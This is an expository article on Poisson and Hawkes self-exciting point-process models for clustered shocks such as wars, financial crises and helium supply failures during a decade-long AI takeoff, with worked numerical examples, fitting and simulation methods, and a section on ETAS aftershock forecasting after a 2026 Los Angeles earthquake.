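# Self-exciting and clustered shock models for wars, financial crises and supply failures during an AI takeoff

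## Why shocks that come in groups need their own models

Clustered shock models are mathematical models of sudden events, such as wars, financial crises and supply failures, that tend to arrive close together. In 2026, for example, strikes on a Qatari gas facility and the effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz during the Iran war left the world short of helium, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026). Chipmakers depend on helium, and ABC News' *China blocks exports of helium, key for chipmaking* (2026) puts Qatar's share of world supply at roughly a third. The European Central Bank's *July 2026 euro area bank lending survey* (2026) found that in the same months euro area banks tightened their lending to firms and closely monitored geopolitical and energy risks. A forecaster who estimated the probability of each event separately and multiplied the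 results would have thought the combination very unlikely.

A *shock* is a sudden event with a date, such as the outbreak of a war, that disrupts an economy or an industry. The closure of the strait qualifies. The tightening of credit probably does not, because no one could name a day on which credit failed. In the second quarter of 2026, the banks that tightened standards for firms outnumbered those that eased them by 7 percentage points, well below the 19 that banks had expected. The difference between the two groups rose to 9 points in the third quarter, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone banks tighten lending as demand weakens*. A run on the banks would have counted as a shock. Anyone who counts shocks has to set a threshold like this, and the count depends on it.

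The *rate* of shocks, also called the intensity, is the expected number of shocks per year at a given moment, given everything that has happened so far. The rate can rise without a shock following. *Global Polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2023) treats the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as an acute risk of a crisis rather than a crisis, because the harm never came. In this case, the rate of nuclear war rose steeply for about two weeks and then fell back.

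A *compound disruption* is two or more shocks of different kinds that overlap in time and whose effects combine. A chipmaker can often get through a helium shortage by paying more, and through a credit squeeze by spending its cash, but if both happen at once, it has to pay more while its cash is running out. Lawrence and colleagues use a narrower term, polycrisis, for crises in several global systems that are causally entangled, and they object to the phrase "perfect storm" because it suggests bad luck. Unrelated shocks that overlap by chance can still be a compound disruption. To judge whether shocks are connected, we compare how often they overlap with how often they would overlap by chance alone.

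An *AI takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from partly automating valuable work, including AI research, to far exceeding human ability. Forecasters disagree about how long it would last. If it lasts ten years, any wars and crises during those years could disrupt it.

### The Poisson process and independence

The simplest way to put a number on those ten years is the Poisson process, the model in which shocks arrive at a rate that past shocks do not affect. Take the rate to be constant and write it λ (lambda). Over T years the expected number of shocks is λT, and the chance of exactly k shocks is

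P(k) = (λT)^k · e^(−λT) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). At 0.3 shocks a year, ten years bring three shocks on average. The chance of none is e^(−3), about 5 percent.

The exponential comes from dividing time into ever shorter intervals. If each of the decade's 3,650 days has an independent 3/3,650 chance of a shock, the chance of a decade with no shocks is (1 − 3/3,650)^3,650, or about 0.0497. As the intervals get shorter, this chance approaches e^(−3), or about 0.0498.

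The multiplication is valid only if the slices are independent, meaning that what happens in one doesn't change the odds in the others. This is a strong assumption when applied to whole years. It means that the chance of at least one shock in a given year stays at 26 percent after a year with three shocks or twenty years with none, so investors would learn nothing from a war about the risk in the following year.

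Independent shocks can still fall close together by chance. At an average of 0.3 shocks a year, a ten-year period has about a 31 percent chance of including at least one calendar year with two or more shocks. One such year is therefore weak evidence that shocks cluster.

Forecasters often also assume that different kinds of shock are independent. Suppose that a war, a financial crisis and a supply failure each have a 10 percent chance in any year. If they are independent, the chance of all three in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one year in a thousand. Now suppose that a financial crisis has a 30 percent chance in a year with a war, and a supply failure has a 50 percent chance in a year with both. The chance of all three becomes 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015, which is fifteen times higher, although each kind of shock can still occur in one year out of ten. These percentages are invented,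 but in general, even accurate rates for each kind of shock are not enough to calculate how often several will occur together.

The two assumptions can fail separately. Wars might occur at random from year to year but always come with a financial crisis. Financial crises might also cluster over time for reasons unrelated to war.

### Three reasons shocks cluster

One shock may trigger another. In July 2026 China, which imports much of its helium from Qatar, temporarily blocked its own helium exports. Gary Ng, an economist at the bank Natixis, told ABC News that China probably wanted to secure supply for local industry. If so, the loss of Qatari helium led to a second loss of supply. Ng expected little effect on the world market because China exports little helium. A triggered shock can therefore be much smaller than the one that triggered it. The standard model of triggering is the Hawkes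 process, in which each shock temporarily raises the rate of further shocks.

An outside event, called a *common shock*, may also cause several disruptions at once without any of them causing another. In 2026, a helium shortage and tighter bank credit both followed the war, but it is doubtful that the shortage caused the tightening. Banks tightened most for carmakers and energy-intensive manufacturers, which suggests that they were reacting to energy and geopolitics rather than to helium. Two of Qatar's three helium plants take their helium from the waste gas of plants that make liquefied natural gas, as the helium consultant Phil Kornbluth explained to Scientific American. With the strait closed, the tankers cannot leave, the storage tanks fill up and the gas plants have to shut down, which cuts off the helium. The closure therefore looks like a shared cause of the helium shortage and the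 tighter credit. Statisticians can also describe the resulting dependence between disruptions with a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one.

Or the underlying danger may rise and fall, making shocks of every kind more likely for a while and then less likely. Lawrence and colleagues separate slow stresses, which build up over years or decades, from trigger events that take days or months. In their account of the 2008 financial crisis, banks had spent years tying their balance sheets together through opaque securities before the collapse of Lehman Brothers set off the defaults. Some stresses can be measured. Taiwan's chipmakers bought nearly 88 percent of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*. This growing dependence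 made a war in the Gulf more likely to cause a supply failure in Taiwan, though it didn't make the war itself more likely. Bank stress tests provide another measure. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, an article for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), report that under the IMF's adverse scenario, banks with 22 percent of global banking assets would fall below their regulatory capital limits, compared with 18 percent a year earlier.

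A Poisson process can have a rate that changes over time. If forecasters knew in advance how the rate would rise and fall, they could put that path into the formula, and past shocks would add no information. In practice they do not know the path, so each shock is evidence that the rate is high. A sensible forecaster therefore raises the estimate after a shock, much as they would if shocks triggered further shocks.

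Lawrence and colleagues use a different classification, adapted from ecology. Their "domino effects" are triggering, their "inter-systemic feedbacks" are mostly triggering in a loop, and their "common stresses" correspond to a danger that several systems share. None of these categories quite fits a sudden outside event that hits several systems on the same day, such as the closure of a strait.

### The same dates from different causes

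A hypothetical country has had twelve shocks in forty years, an average of 0.3 a year. All twelve fell in four of those years, each of which had one war, one financial crisis and one supply failure. If twelve shocks were spread at random over forty years, the chance that they would fall in four years, three in each, would be about two in a billion. Forecasters can therefore reject a constant-rate Poisson process, but they can't tell from the dates which model should replace it.

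Each war may have triggered the other two shocks. Or a neighbouring state may have collapsed four times, and each collapse started a border war, ruined the banks that had lent to the neighbour and cut off a raw material. Or the country may have had four years of weak government and heavy debt, when the rate of shocks was about three a year instead of near zero. Even if the war always came first, that would not show that it caused the other shocks, because a neighbour's collapse may cause fighting at the border before it causes losses at the banks.

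The three explanations lead to different forecasts once something new happens. Suppose a war breaks out in year 41 over a local accident, while the neighbour is stable and the government is strong. A forecaster who believes in triggering now expects two more shocks within the year, while one who believes either of the other explanations has no reason to expect more than before. If instead the neighbour collapses and nothing else has happened yet, only the forecaster who blames the neighbour expects three shocks. Finally, suppose a war, a financial crisis and a supply failure have all struck by the end of June. A forecaster who blames the neighbour expects few further shocks, but one who thinks the country is in a dangerous year still expects three a year, so one or two more by the end of December.

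The right remedy also depends on the explanation. Under each one, the country can expect three shocks over the next ten years, one of them a war. If wars trigger the other shocks, preventing all wars would cut the expected number from three to zero. If the neighbour or the dangerous years are the cause, it would cut the number only to two, because the financial crisis and the supply failure would happen anyway. Lending less to the neighbour and buying raw materials elsewhere would help if the neighbour is the cause, and paying down debt would help if debt makes some years dangerous. A government with a limited budget could easily spend all of it on the wrong remedy.

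All three explanations imply that the Poisson forecast is wrong. Suppose that groups of three shocks arrive independently, at an average of one group per decade. The chance of a decade without any shock is then e^(−1), or 37 percent, compared with 5 percent for a Poisson process with the same average number of shocks. The chance that at least one year in the decade contains three shocks is 63 percent, compared with less than 4 percent for the Poisson process. A forecaster who ignores the grouping therefore overestimates the chance of at least one shock and greatly underestimates the chance of several in the same year.

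### What an AI takeoff depends on

That error matters for a ten-year AI takeoff because a takeoff needs chips, power, capital and trade at the same time, and plenty of one does not make up for a lack of another. At 0.3 shocks a year, even the Poisson process gives a one-year takeoff a 26 percent chance of meeting a shock and a ten-year takeoff a 95 percent chance. The supplies also share weak points. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reports that the war had cut off about 30 percent of the world's helium and that other non-reactive gases would cost far more. Kornbluth estimated the net shortage at only about 15 percent, because the market had entered the war with a surplus of about the same size. A second loss of supply in the same months would have had no surplus left to offset it. Vamvakidis and Wu describe 14 circular deals among AI firms since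 2023, with about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt exchanged for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue, so trouble at one firm lowers the revenue that others are counting on. They add that higher bond yields, caused partly by higher energy prices, could depress the value of AI-related assets, and that governments have much less room than in the past to support their economies after a shock. In April 2026 the IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* warned that AI investment could slow significantly if the war persisted, though it judged the effect on financial stability modest. By October Vamvakidis and Wu still found markets resilient, so the evidence so far shows more exposure than damage.

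## The Hawkes process: how one shock raises the chance of the next

In *Spectra of some self-exciting and mutually exciting point processes*, Hawkes (1971) dropped the Poisson assumption that past events leave the rate unchanged and let each event raise the rate of later ones. He suggested epidemics as one use, because each case makes further cases more likely. Few people took up the model at first. In their review *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024) report that seismologists adapted it to earthquakes later in the 1970s, and they suspect that finance explains its popularity over the past 20 years.

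In a Hawkes process the rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − t_i)

Here t_i is the date of shock i, and the sum (Σ) runs over every shock before t. The first term, μ (mu), is the *background rate*, the rate of shocks that no earlier shock in the model triggered. A background shock still has causes, such as a border dispute, but they lie outside the model. The function φ (phi) is the *triggering kernel*, which describes how much one shock raises the rate, and for how long. Since t − t_i is the time since shock i, a war ten months ago adds φ(ten months) to today's rate. The effects of several past shocks add up.

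The total area under φ is the *branching ratio*, n, the average number of further shocks that one shock triggers directly. Just as a Poisson process with rate λ gives λT expected shocks over T years, adding up the extra rate over all future time gives the expected number of extra shocks.

### Three shocks, worked by hand

The most common kernel is exponential:

φ(t) = nβe^(−βt)

The parameter β (beta) sets how fast the effect fades, and the average delay between a shock and one it triggers directly is 1/β. An invented example, with time in years, uses μ = 0.15, n = 0.5 and β = 2. These values give a long-run average of 0.3 shocks a year, the same as in the earlier Poisson examples. Each shock raises the rate by nβ = 1 per year, and that increase halves about every four months.

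Suppose that a country starts its record with two quiet years and then has three shocks.

| Date of shock | Rate just before | Rate just after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January, year 3 | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| 1 July, year 3 | 0.52 | 1.52 |
| 1 January, year 5 | 0.22 | 1.22 |

By 1 July, half a year after the first shock, the increase has shrunk from 1 to e^(−1), or 0.37, so the rate is 0.15 + 0.37 = 0.52. The second shock adds another 1. Over the next year and a half, the combined increase of 1.37 shrinks by a factor of e^(−3), to 0.07, which leaves a rate of 0.22. The third shock raises the rate to 1.22, and after another year without shocks it falls to 0.29.

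With an exponential kernel, a forecaster can do this calculation without the full list of shock dates. The effect of every past shock decays at the same rate, so the forecaster can keep one running total that shrinks at that rate and add 1 to it at each new shock. Laub and colleagues say this convenience is why the exponential kernel is the default choice.

After the first shock, the chance of another within a year is 44 percent. In a year that starts with no recent shocks, the chance of one is 14 percent. A Poisson process with the same long-run average gives 26 percent in both cases.

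### Kernels with a longer memory

A power-law kernel fades much more slowly:

φ(t) = n · (p − 1)/c · (1 + t/c)^(−p)

where c sets the time scale and p, which must exceed 1, sets how steeply the effect falls. With n = 0.5, p = 2 and c = 0.5, each shock again raises the rate by 1 at first and triggers half a shock on average. After one year the two kernels still look alike, at 0.14 for the exponential and 0.11 for the power law. After five years the exponential has fallen to 0.00005 and the power law only to 0.008. About one in eleven of the directly triggered shocks now arrives more than five years after the shock that triggered it, compared with one in 22,000 under the exponential kernel.

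One old war still adds little, since 0.008 is small compared with a background rate of 0.15. The effect is much larger when p is close to 1. With p = 1.2 and the same initial increase, 46 percent of directly triggered shocks would arrive after more than five years, and a forecaster would struggle to tell them from background shocks. Seismologists prefer the power law because, as Laub and colleagues note, the aftershocks of a large earthquake can continue for ten years or more, but wars and financial crises may not follow the same curve.

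The kernel also need not fall from the start. Hawkes mentioned kernels with a hump some time after the shock. A factory with a six-month stock of a raw material keeps running until the stock runs out, so a distant war might raise the rate of supply failures mainly half a year later.

### The family tree

In 1974 Hawkes and Oakes proved, in *A cluster process representation of a self-exciting process*, that the same process can also be described as a kind of family tree. Background shocks arrive as a Poisson process at rate μ. Each shock directly triggers further shocks, called its "offspring", whose number follows a Poisson distribution with mean n. Each offspring arrives after a random delay, which averages six months under the exponential kernel above. The offspring have offspring in the same way, until a generation has none. A background shock and all the shocks it triggers, directly or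 indirectly, form a *cluster*.

The two descriptions agree because independent Poisson streams merge into one stream whose rate is the sum of their rates. Just before the third shock in the example, three streams were running: background shocks at 0.15 a year, offspring of the first shock at 0.02 and offspring of the second at 0.05. These rates add up to the 0.22 in the table.

The same sum gives the probability that an earlier shock triggered a later one, which is the earlier shock's contribution to the rate divided by the total rate (Lima, 2023, *Hawkes Processes Modeling, Inference, and Control*). There is therefore a 69 percent chance that the third shock is a background shock, a 23 percent chance that the second triggered it and an 8 percent chance that the first did. There is a 71 percent chance that the first shock triggered the second. These probabilities are only as reliable as the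 assumed values of μ, n and β. The tree of which shock triggered which never appears in the data, because only the dates and types of the events remain (*Exponential moments for Hawkes processes under minimal assumptions*, 2025).

The tree makes the main averages easy to derive. Let S be the average number of shocks in a cluster. A cluster contains one background shock and, on average, n offspring, each of which heads a smaller cluster that also averages S shocks. So S = 1 + nS, and if n is below 1,

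S = 1/(1 − n)

Background shocks arrive at rate μ, and each starts a cluster that averages S = 1/(1 − n) shocks, including itself, so the long-run rate is μ/(1 − n). All but the first shock in each cluster are triggered by other shocks, so the triggered share of all shocks is (S − 1)/S, which equals the branching ratio n. With n = 0.5 and μ = 0.15 a year, clusters average two shocks, the long-run rate is 0.3 a year and half of all shocks are triggered.

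*A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues, 2017) shows an example with nine events in three clusters of six, two and one. Earlier events triggered six of the nine, or two-thirds, so the average cluster has 1/(1 − 2/3) = 3 events.

A forecaster who knows only the long-run rate cannot work out n. A background rate of 0.15 with n = 0.5 gives 0.3 shocks a year, and so does a background rate of 0.03 with n = 0.9. But preventing one background shock prevents two shocks on average in the first case and ten in the second.

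### How large clusters get

Averages hide most of what matters about clusters, because a few large ones contain many of the shocks. Daw (2022), in *Conditional Uniformity and Hawkes Processes*, gives the chance that a cluster contains exactly k shocks, which follows the Borel distribution:

P(k) = e^(−nk) · (nk)^(k−1) / k!

The first few cases are easy to check. A cluster of one is a background shock with no offspring, which has probability e^(−n). A cluster of two is a background shock with exactly one offspring (probability ne^(−n)) that has no offspring itself (probability e^(−n)), which gives ne^(−2n). A cluster of three can be a chain, in which the first shock triggers the second and the second triggers the third, or a fork, in which the first triggers both others. The chain has probability n²e^(−3n), and the fork has half that.

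| Shocks in the cluster | n = 0.5 | n = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.7% | 40.7% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 14.9% |
| 3 | 8.4% | 8.2% |
| 4 | 4.5% | 5.3% |
| 5 to 9 | 6.7% | 12.4% |
| 10 or more | 1.4% | 18.6% |
| Mean | 2 | 10 |
| Variance, n/(1 − n)³ | 4 | 900 |

At n = 0.5, most background shocks trigger no further shocks. Clusters of five or more shocks make up 8 percent of all clusters but contain about 30 percent of all shocks. Even at n = 0.9, two in five background shocks trigger no others, so several isolated wars or crises in a row would be weak evidence that n is low.

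The size of a cluster depends only on n, and the kernel affects only its timing. The duration of a cluster is much harder to calculate. Before Daw's work, mathematicians had only bounds and numerical approximations for it, even for the simplest kernels. Daw showed that under the exponential kernel the duration is equivalent to the sum of a random number of exponential waiting times. For a disrupted industry, duration can matter as much as size, since five shocks in one year are usually harder to absorb than five in eight years.

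### As the branching ratio approaches 1

If μ stays at 0.15, raising n from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the long-run rate from 0.3 to 1.5 shocks a year, and n = 0.99 raises it to 15. But a forecaster who keeps the long-run rate at 0.3 to match a historical record has to lower μ as n rises. At n = 0.9, μ falls to 0.03, so the country averages one cluster every 33 years and ten shocks per cluster.

The after-effects of a shock also last longer when n is higher. Under the exponential kernel, the expected extra rate, including the effect of indirect offspring, fades in proportion to e^(−β(1−n)t). With β = 2, the extra rate takes one year to fall to 37 percent of its starting value when n = 0.5, and five years, half of a ten-year takeoff, when n = 0.9. The direct effect of each shock fades at the same speed in both cases.

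At n = 1, every cluster eventually ends, but the average cluster size is infinite. When n is above 1, some clusters never end. The chance q that a cluster dies out is the smaller solution of q = e^(−n(1−q)). For n = 1.5, q is 0.42, so 58 percent of background shocks would start a cluster that never ends. With that n and β = 2, the expected rate of shocks would eventually grow by a factor of about 2.7 every year.

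In an earlier survey, *Hawkes Processes*, Laub, Taimre and Pollett (2015) describe this growth as an explosion. Under ordinary kernels, however, the number of shocks in any finite period stays finite even when n is 1 or more, as Costa and Ligonnière (2026) prove in *A branching construction for nonlinear Hawkes processes*. A ten-year forecast with n above 1 therefore makes mathematical sense. Such a model does not fit the past, because a process that had run for centuries with n above 1 would not have left a record with a few shocks per decade. If n ever exceeds 1 for wars and crises, either it soon falls again or something outside the basic model stops the cascade.

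### Simulating a decade

Formulas give averages, but a forecaster who wants the chance of, say, three shocks in one year usually has to simulate. The standard method is thinning, in a version that the seismologist Yosihiko Ogata published in 1981. It relies on the fact that, with a falling kernel, the rate can only fall until the next shock, so the current rate is an upper limit. Laub and colleagues set out the steps in their 2015 survey:

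1. Take the current rate as the limit, M.
2. Draw a random waiting time from an exponential distribution with mean 1/M, and move the clock forward by that amount.
3. Calculate the true rate, λ, at the new time.
4. Accept a shock there with probability λ/M. If it is accepted, the rate jumps by nβ. If not, there is no shock, but the clock stays at the new time.
5. Return to the first step, and stop when the clock passes ten years.

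In the example, the rate just after the first shock is 1.15. The first random draw gives a wait of 0.60 years. By then the true rate has fallen to 0.45, so the candidate has a 39 percent chance of acceptance. It is rejected, and the limit drops to 0.45. The next draw gives a further wait of 0.50 years, when the true rate is 0.26 and the chance of acceptance is 58 percent. This candidate is accepted, so the computer records a shock 1.10 years after the first, and the rate jumps to 1.26. The method works because candidates arrive at rate M and the computer keeps a fraction λ/M of them, so the accepted shocks arrive at rate λ. For a kernel with a hump, the limit has to be high enough to cover the later rise.

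A programmer can also simulate the family tree directly by drawing the background shocks, then their offspring, and so on through later generations. The 2015 survey included a faulty version of this method that stopped after the first generation of offspring. Laub and colleagues corrected it in their 2024 review and found the same mistake in two later publications. The faulty version produces clusters of 1.5 shocks on average instead of 2 at n = 0.5, and 1.9 instead of 10 at n = 0.9, so the error grows as clustering gets stronger.

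The expected number of shocks also depends on how recently one occurred. With the example's values, a decade that begins with no recent shocks has 2.85 shocks on average, while one that begins the day after a shock has 3.85. A simulation that starts in the middle of a war should therefore start with a rate above the background rate.

The difference of one shock between the two decades is the average number of descendants of the earlier shock, n/(1 − n).

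### Fitting the model to a record

To estimate μ, n and β from real dates, statisticians usually choose the values that make the observed record most probable. The likelihood of a record with k shocks is

L = λ(t_1) × λ(t_2) × … × λ(t_k) × e^(−Λ)

where Λ (capital lambda) is the area under the rate over the whole record, or the number of shocks that the model led one to expect. The formula comes from the same division into short intervals as the Poisson formula. Each interval with a shock contributes the rate at that moment, and the many intervals without one combine into the exponential. A good fit therefore has a high rate when shocks happened and a low rate otherwise.

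Fitting is a loop. The computer starts with trial values, works out the rate just before each shock, calculates Λ, and combines them into the logarithm of L, which is easier to handle than a product of many small numbers. It then adjusts the values and repeats until L stops rising. For the exponential kernel and a record of T years,

Λ = μT + n Σ (1 − e^(−β(T − t_i)))

With a general kernel, each round of fitting compares every pair of shocks, or about 500,000 pairs for a record of 1,000 shocks. The exponential kernel needs only one step per shock, because a single number carries forward the influence of all earlier shocks. The records of wars and financial crises are so short that speed hardly matters.

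The three-shock example shows that a short record can barely distinguish a Hawkes process from a Poisson process. If the record covers ten years, the example's Hawkes values and a Poisson process at 0.3 shocks a year both give Λ = 3, so their likelihoods differ only through the rates at the three shocks. The product of those rates is 0.15 × 0.52 × 0.22, or 0.017, for the Hawkes process and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027, for the Poisson process. The Hawkes process has a higher rate at the second shock but lower rates at the other two, and overall the Poisson process makes the dates 1.6 times as probable. Even though two of the three shocks came six months apart, the best-fitting Hawkes process has n near 0.1 and makes the dates only about 1 percent more probable than the Poisson process does.

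The likelihood is often nearly flat around its peak, and Laub and colleagues warn that the estimates can then depend on the starting values. A common alternative, the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, uses the family tree. It starts with trial values, calculates the probability that each shock was triggered, re-estimates n as the average of those probabilities, and repeats with the new values. In the example the probabilities are 0, 71 and 31 percent, so the first round lowers n from 0.5 to 0.34. Both methods give biased estimates of n when the sample is small.

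The best-fitting Hawkes process may still fit badly, so a fitted model also needs to be checked. The usual check replaces each shock's date with the number of shocks expected under the model by that date. On that scale, if the model is right, the shocks form a Poisson process with a rate of 1. In the example, the gaps become 0.30, 0.39 and 0.87, followed by 1.43 without a shock. With hundreds of shocks, a statistician could test whether such gaps are independent and exponentially distributed, but four numbers are too few.

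Many historical datasets give only the number of events per year, which hides the order of shocks within a year. *Neural Networks for Parameter Estimation of the Discretely Observed Hawkes Process* (2025) uses neural networks to estimate the process's parameters from such counts. In one test on simulated data, the networks accurately recovered both the kernel and a background rate that rose and fell in a regular cycle. The simulated data covered ten full cycles of known length, far more than we have for wars.

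### Bigger shocks, quiet periods and changing backgrounds

The basic model treats every shock alike, but the closure of a major strait probably triggers more further shocks than a minor supplier's brief export ban does. A *marked* Hawkes process gives each shock a size and lets larger shocks trigger more others. The branching ratio is then an average over shocks of all sizes, and the process is stable if that average is below 1, even if the largest shocks each trigger several others.

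*Delayed Hawkes birth-death processes* (2023) works out cluster sizes when the expected number of offspring varies randomly from shock to shock. If that number is exponentially distributed with mean 0.5, rather than fixed at 0.5, the average cluster still has two shocks, but the variance of cluster size rises from 4 to 6. The share of shocks that trigger nothing rises from 61 to 67 percent, and the share of clusters that reach ten shocks rises from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. Treating all shocks as equal understates the risk of very large clusters. Models with several kinds of shock that trigger each other replace n with a table of numbers.

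Shocks can also make further shocks less likely. A strait that is already closed cannot close again, and a government may tighten bank rules after a crisis. Statisticians call this inhibition and model it with a kernel that is negative for some delays, plus a rule that the rate can never fall below zero. The family tree no longer works as a description of the process, because a shock can cancel the offspring of others. Costa and Ligonnière fix this by growing the tree of an ordinary Hawkes process with a higher rate, then removing some shocks and all their descendants, with probabilities that depend on which earlier shocks survived.

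They applied this to a process in which each event is followed by a quiet period when no others can occur. If the quiet period starts at once, the number of events grows only in proportion to time, even for n far above 1. For example, if each event rules out others for six months, a decade can contain at most about twenty. If the quiet period starts after a delay, events can multiply in the meantime, and the total may grow exponentially. By analogy, emergency measures could contain a cascade if they took effect within days but not if they came months later, although real measures rarely cut the rate to zero.

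The background rate can also vary. In a *renewal* Hawkes process, it depends on the time since the last background shock, so it can represent tension that builds up again after each war. Cui, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Renewal Hawkes Processes*, add versions in which an outside event can also reset the background rate, and use them to work out when to replace machinery whose failures cascade. The same mathematics could describe a peace treaty or a change of government that resets the risk of war, but that would first need evidence that such events do reset it.

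*Passive Market Impact* (2024), a paper on trading, gives a formula for the expected rate when the background rate varies over time. Suppose the background rate doubles to 0.30 for one dangerous year and then returns to 0.15. With the values used here, the country can expect an extra 0.15 background shocks during that year and eventually another 0.15 triggered shocks. Almost two-thirds of those triggered shocks arrive after the dangerous year ends.

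*Hawkes process with a diffusion-driven baseline* (2025) makes the background rate depend on an outside variable that fluctuates randomly, and gives a test of whether that variable affects the rate. For supply failures, the variable might be the share of a raw material that comes from one country. *Likelihood inference of the non-stationary Hawkes process with non-exponential kernel* (Kwan, Chen and Dunsmuir, 2024) gives the theory for fitting a changing background rate together with a kernel such as the power law. *A non-local estimator for locally stationary Hawkes processes* (2025) lets the branching ratio change over time, as it might if banks became more closely connected. The guarantees for these methods generally hold for long records with many events.

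A model with a changing background rate can include both triggering and the dangerous years described earlier, but it is hard to tell from the data how much of the clustering comes from each. Hawkes showed in his first paper that a self-exciting process can have exactly the same average rate, and the same correlations between events at every time lag, as a process in which the rate varies randomly and no event triggers another.

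## Aftershock forecasting: the best-tested use of self-exciting models

This ambiguity is less of a problem for earthquakes, because seismologists have physical evidence of triggering as well as dates. An earthquake raises the stress on some of the rock around it, and aftershocks concentrate where the stress rose (Zhu 2026, *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models*). Researchers also use self-exciting models for crime and infectious disease, but *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (Reinhart 2017) describes them as most developed in seismology.

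The standard self-exciting model of aftershocks is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model, which Yosihiko Ogata published in 1988. It is a marked Hawkes process in which the mark is the earthquake's magnitude. *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) reports that government agencies in California, New Zealand, Italy, Japan and Switzerland have adopted ETAS for forecasting.

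### Three laws in one formula

ETAS combines three regularities that seismologists had already found in earthquake records.

The *Omori-Utsu law* describes how the rate of aftershocks falls over time. In 1894 Fusakichi Omori found that the rate is roughly inversely proportional to the time since the main earthquake, so the first day has about ten times as many aftershocks as the tenth. In 1961 Tokuji Utsu added the exponent p, which gives the power-law kernel from the previous section, K/(t + c)^p.

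The *productivity law* says that larger earthquakes trigger more aftershocks. On average, an earthquake of magnitude m directly triggers

k(m) = k₀ · e^(a(m − M_c))

others. Here M_c is the smallest magnitude that the forecaster counts, k₀ is the number that an earthquake of that size triggers, and a sets how steeply the number rises with magnitude.

Under the *Gutenberg-Richter law*, earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more are about ten times as common as those of magnitude 5 or more, and the same ratio holds for each further step of one magnitude. ETAS applies this law to every earthquake, whatever triggered it, so an aftershock has a small chance of being larger than the earthquake before it. When that happens, seismologists rename the earlier earthquake a foreshock, but ETAS needs no special rule for it. In 2011, for example, a magnitude 7.3 foreshock off Japan came two days before the magnitude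 9.1 earthquake.

To see how the laws interact, suppose in an invented example that a catalogue starts at magnitude 3, that a magnitude 3 earthquake directly triggers 0.1 others on average, and that each extra unit of magnitude multiplies this number by 6.3. A magnitude 5 then directly triggers about 4 others and a magnitude 7 about 160. But large earthquakes are rare, so the branching ratio, which is the average number that each earthquake directly triggers, is only 0.45 if magnitudes stop at 8. Earthquakes between magnitude 3 and 4 account for 41 percent of all direct triggering because they are so common, although each triggers few others.

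Forecasters usually want to know where aftershocks will strike as well as when. Stockman and colleagues use this intensity for time t and place x:

λ(t, x) = μ + Σ k · e^(a(m_i − M_c)) · e^(−(t − t_i)/τ) · (t − t_i + c)^(−(1+ω)) · (r_i² + d · e^(γ(m_i − M_c)))^(−(1+ρ))

The sum runs over all earlier earthquakes, and r_i is the distance from earthquake i to x.

| Parameter | What it does |
|---|---|
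| μ | Background rate per unit of area |
| k | Overall strength of triggering |
| a | How much more a larger earthquake triggers |
| c | How long the rate stays near its peak before it starts to fall |
| ω | How steeply the rate then falls (p = 1 + ω) |
| τ | The time after which triggering dies away faster than the power law |
| d | The size of the area around a small earthquake where most of its aftershocks fall |
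| γ | How much that area grows with magnitude |
| ρ | How steeply triggering falls with distance |

### A forecast for Los Angeles

On 28 November 2026 a magnitude 5.0 earthquake struck off Manhattan Beach, in the Los Angeles area. The US Geological Survey (USGS) publishes a forecast after earthquakes of this size. It waits at least 20 minutes for the estimated magnitude to settle, then calculates a first forecast from that magnitude and parameter values that worked for earlier earthquakes in similar regions. As aftershocks arrive, it combines those parameter values with ones fitted to the new sequence.

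Updating matters because aftershock sequences differ so much. The seismologist Lucy Jones noted that a recent magnitude 5 earthquake near Soledad had hundreds of aftershocks, while a magnitude 3.9 in Commerce had almost none (Silverman 2026, *Los Angeles earthquake*). She described the Manhattan Beach sequence as slightly above average. It had more than 100 aftershocks by the next day, including three of magnitude 4 or more.

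The USGS uses either ETAS or the simpler Reasenberg-Jones model, in which only the main earthquake triggers aftershocks. Grace L. (2026), in *Manhattan Beach Earthquake*, gives the probabilities from the update that the agency issued 18 hours after the earthquake:

| Period | Chance of an aftershock of magnitude 4 or more | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 12% | 0.13 |
| One week | 33% | 0.40 |
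| One month | 51% | 0.71 |
| One year | 78% | 1.51 |

The last column uses the Poisson formula, in which an expected number N of events gives a 1 − e^(−N) chance of at least one. This is only approximate, because aftershocks also cluster. Aftershock rates fade slowly under the Omori-Utsu law, so more than half of the aftershocks expected within a year would come after the first month.

The Gutenberg-Richter law then gives the chance of a larger earthquake. If forecasters expect 0.40 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in a week, they should expect about 0.04 of magnitude 5 or more, which is a 3.9 percent chance of at least one. The USGS put the chance of an earthquake larger than the first at 3.8 percent, down from about 5 percent the day before.

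The 3.8 percent forecast was about 25 times the chance in an ordinary week. The Los Angeles Basin had not had an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more since March 2014, and a rate of one in almost 13 years gives a weekly chance of about 0.15 percent. The forecast also covered only the area around the sequence, so if a tenth of the basin's earthquakes normally happen there, the risk had risen 250-fold. Even so, there was a 96 percent chance that no larger earthquake would follow that week.

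According to the USGS's *Can you predict earthquakes?*, no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake. *EPBench* (2025), a benchmark for short-term prediction, reports a false-alarm rate of about 90 percent for ETAS, but a model can give correct probabilities and still produce many false alarms when used for yes-or-no predictions. If a city evacuated every time the forecast chance reached 3.8 percent, about 25 of every 26 evacuations would be unnecessary even if that probability were exactly right.

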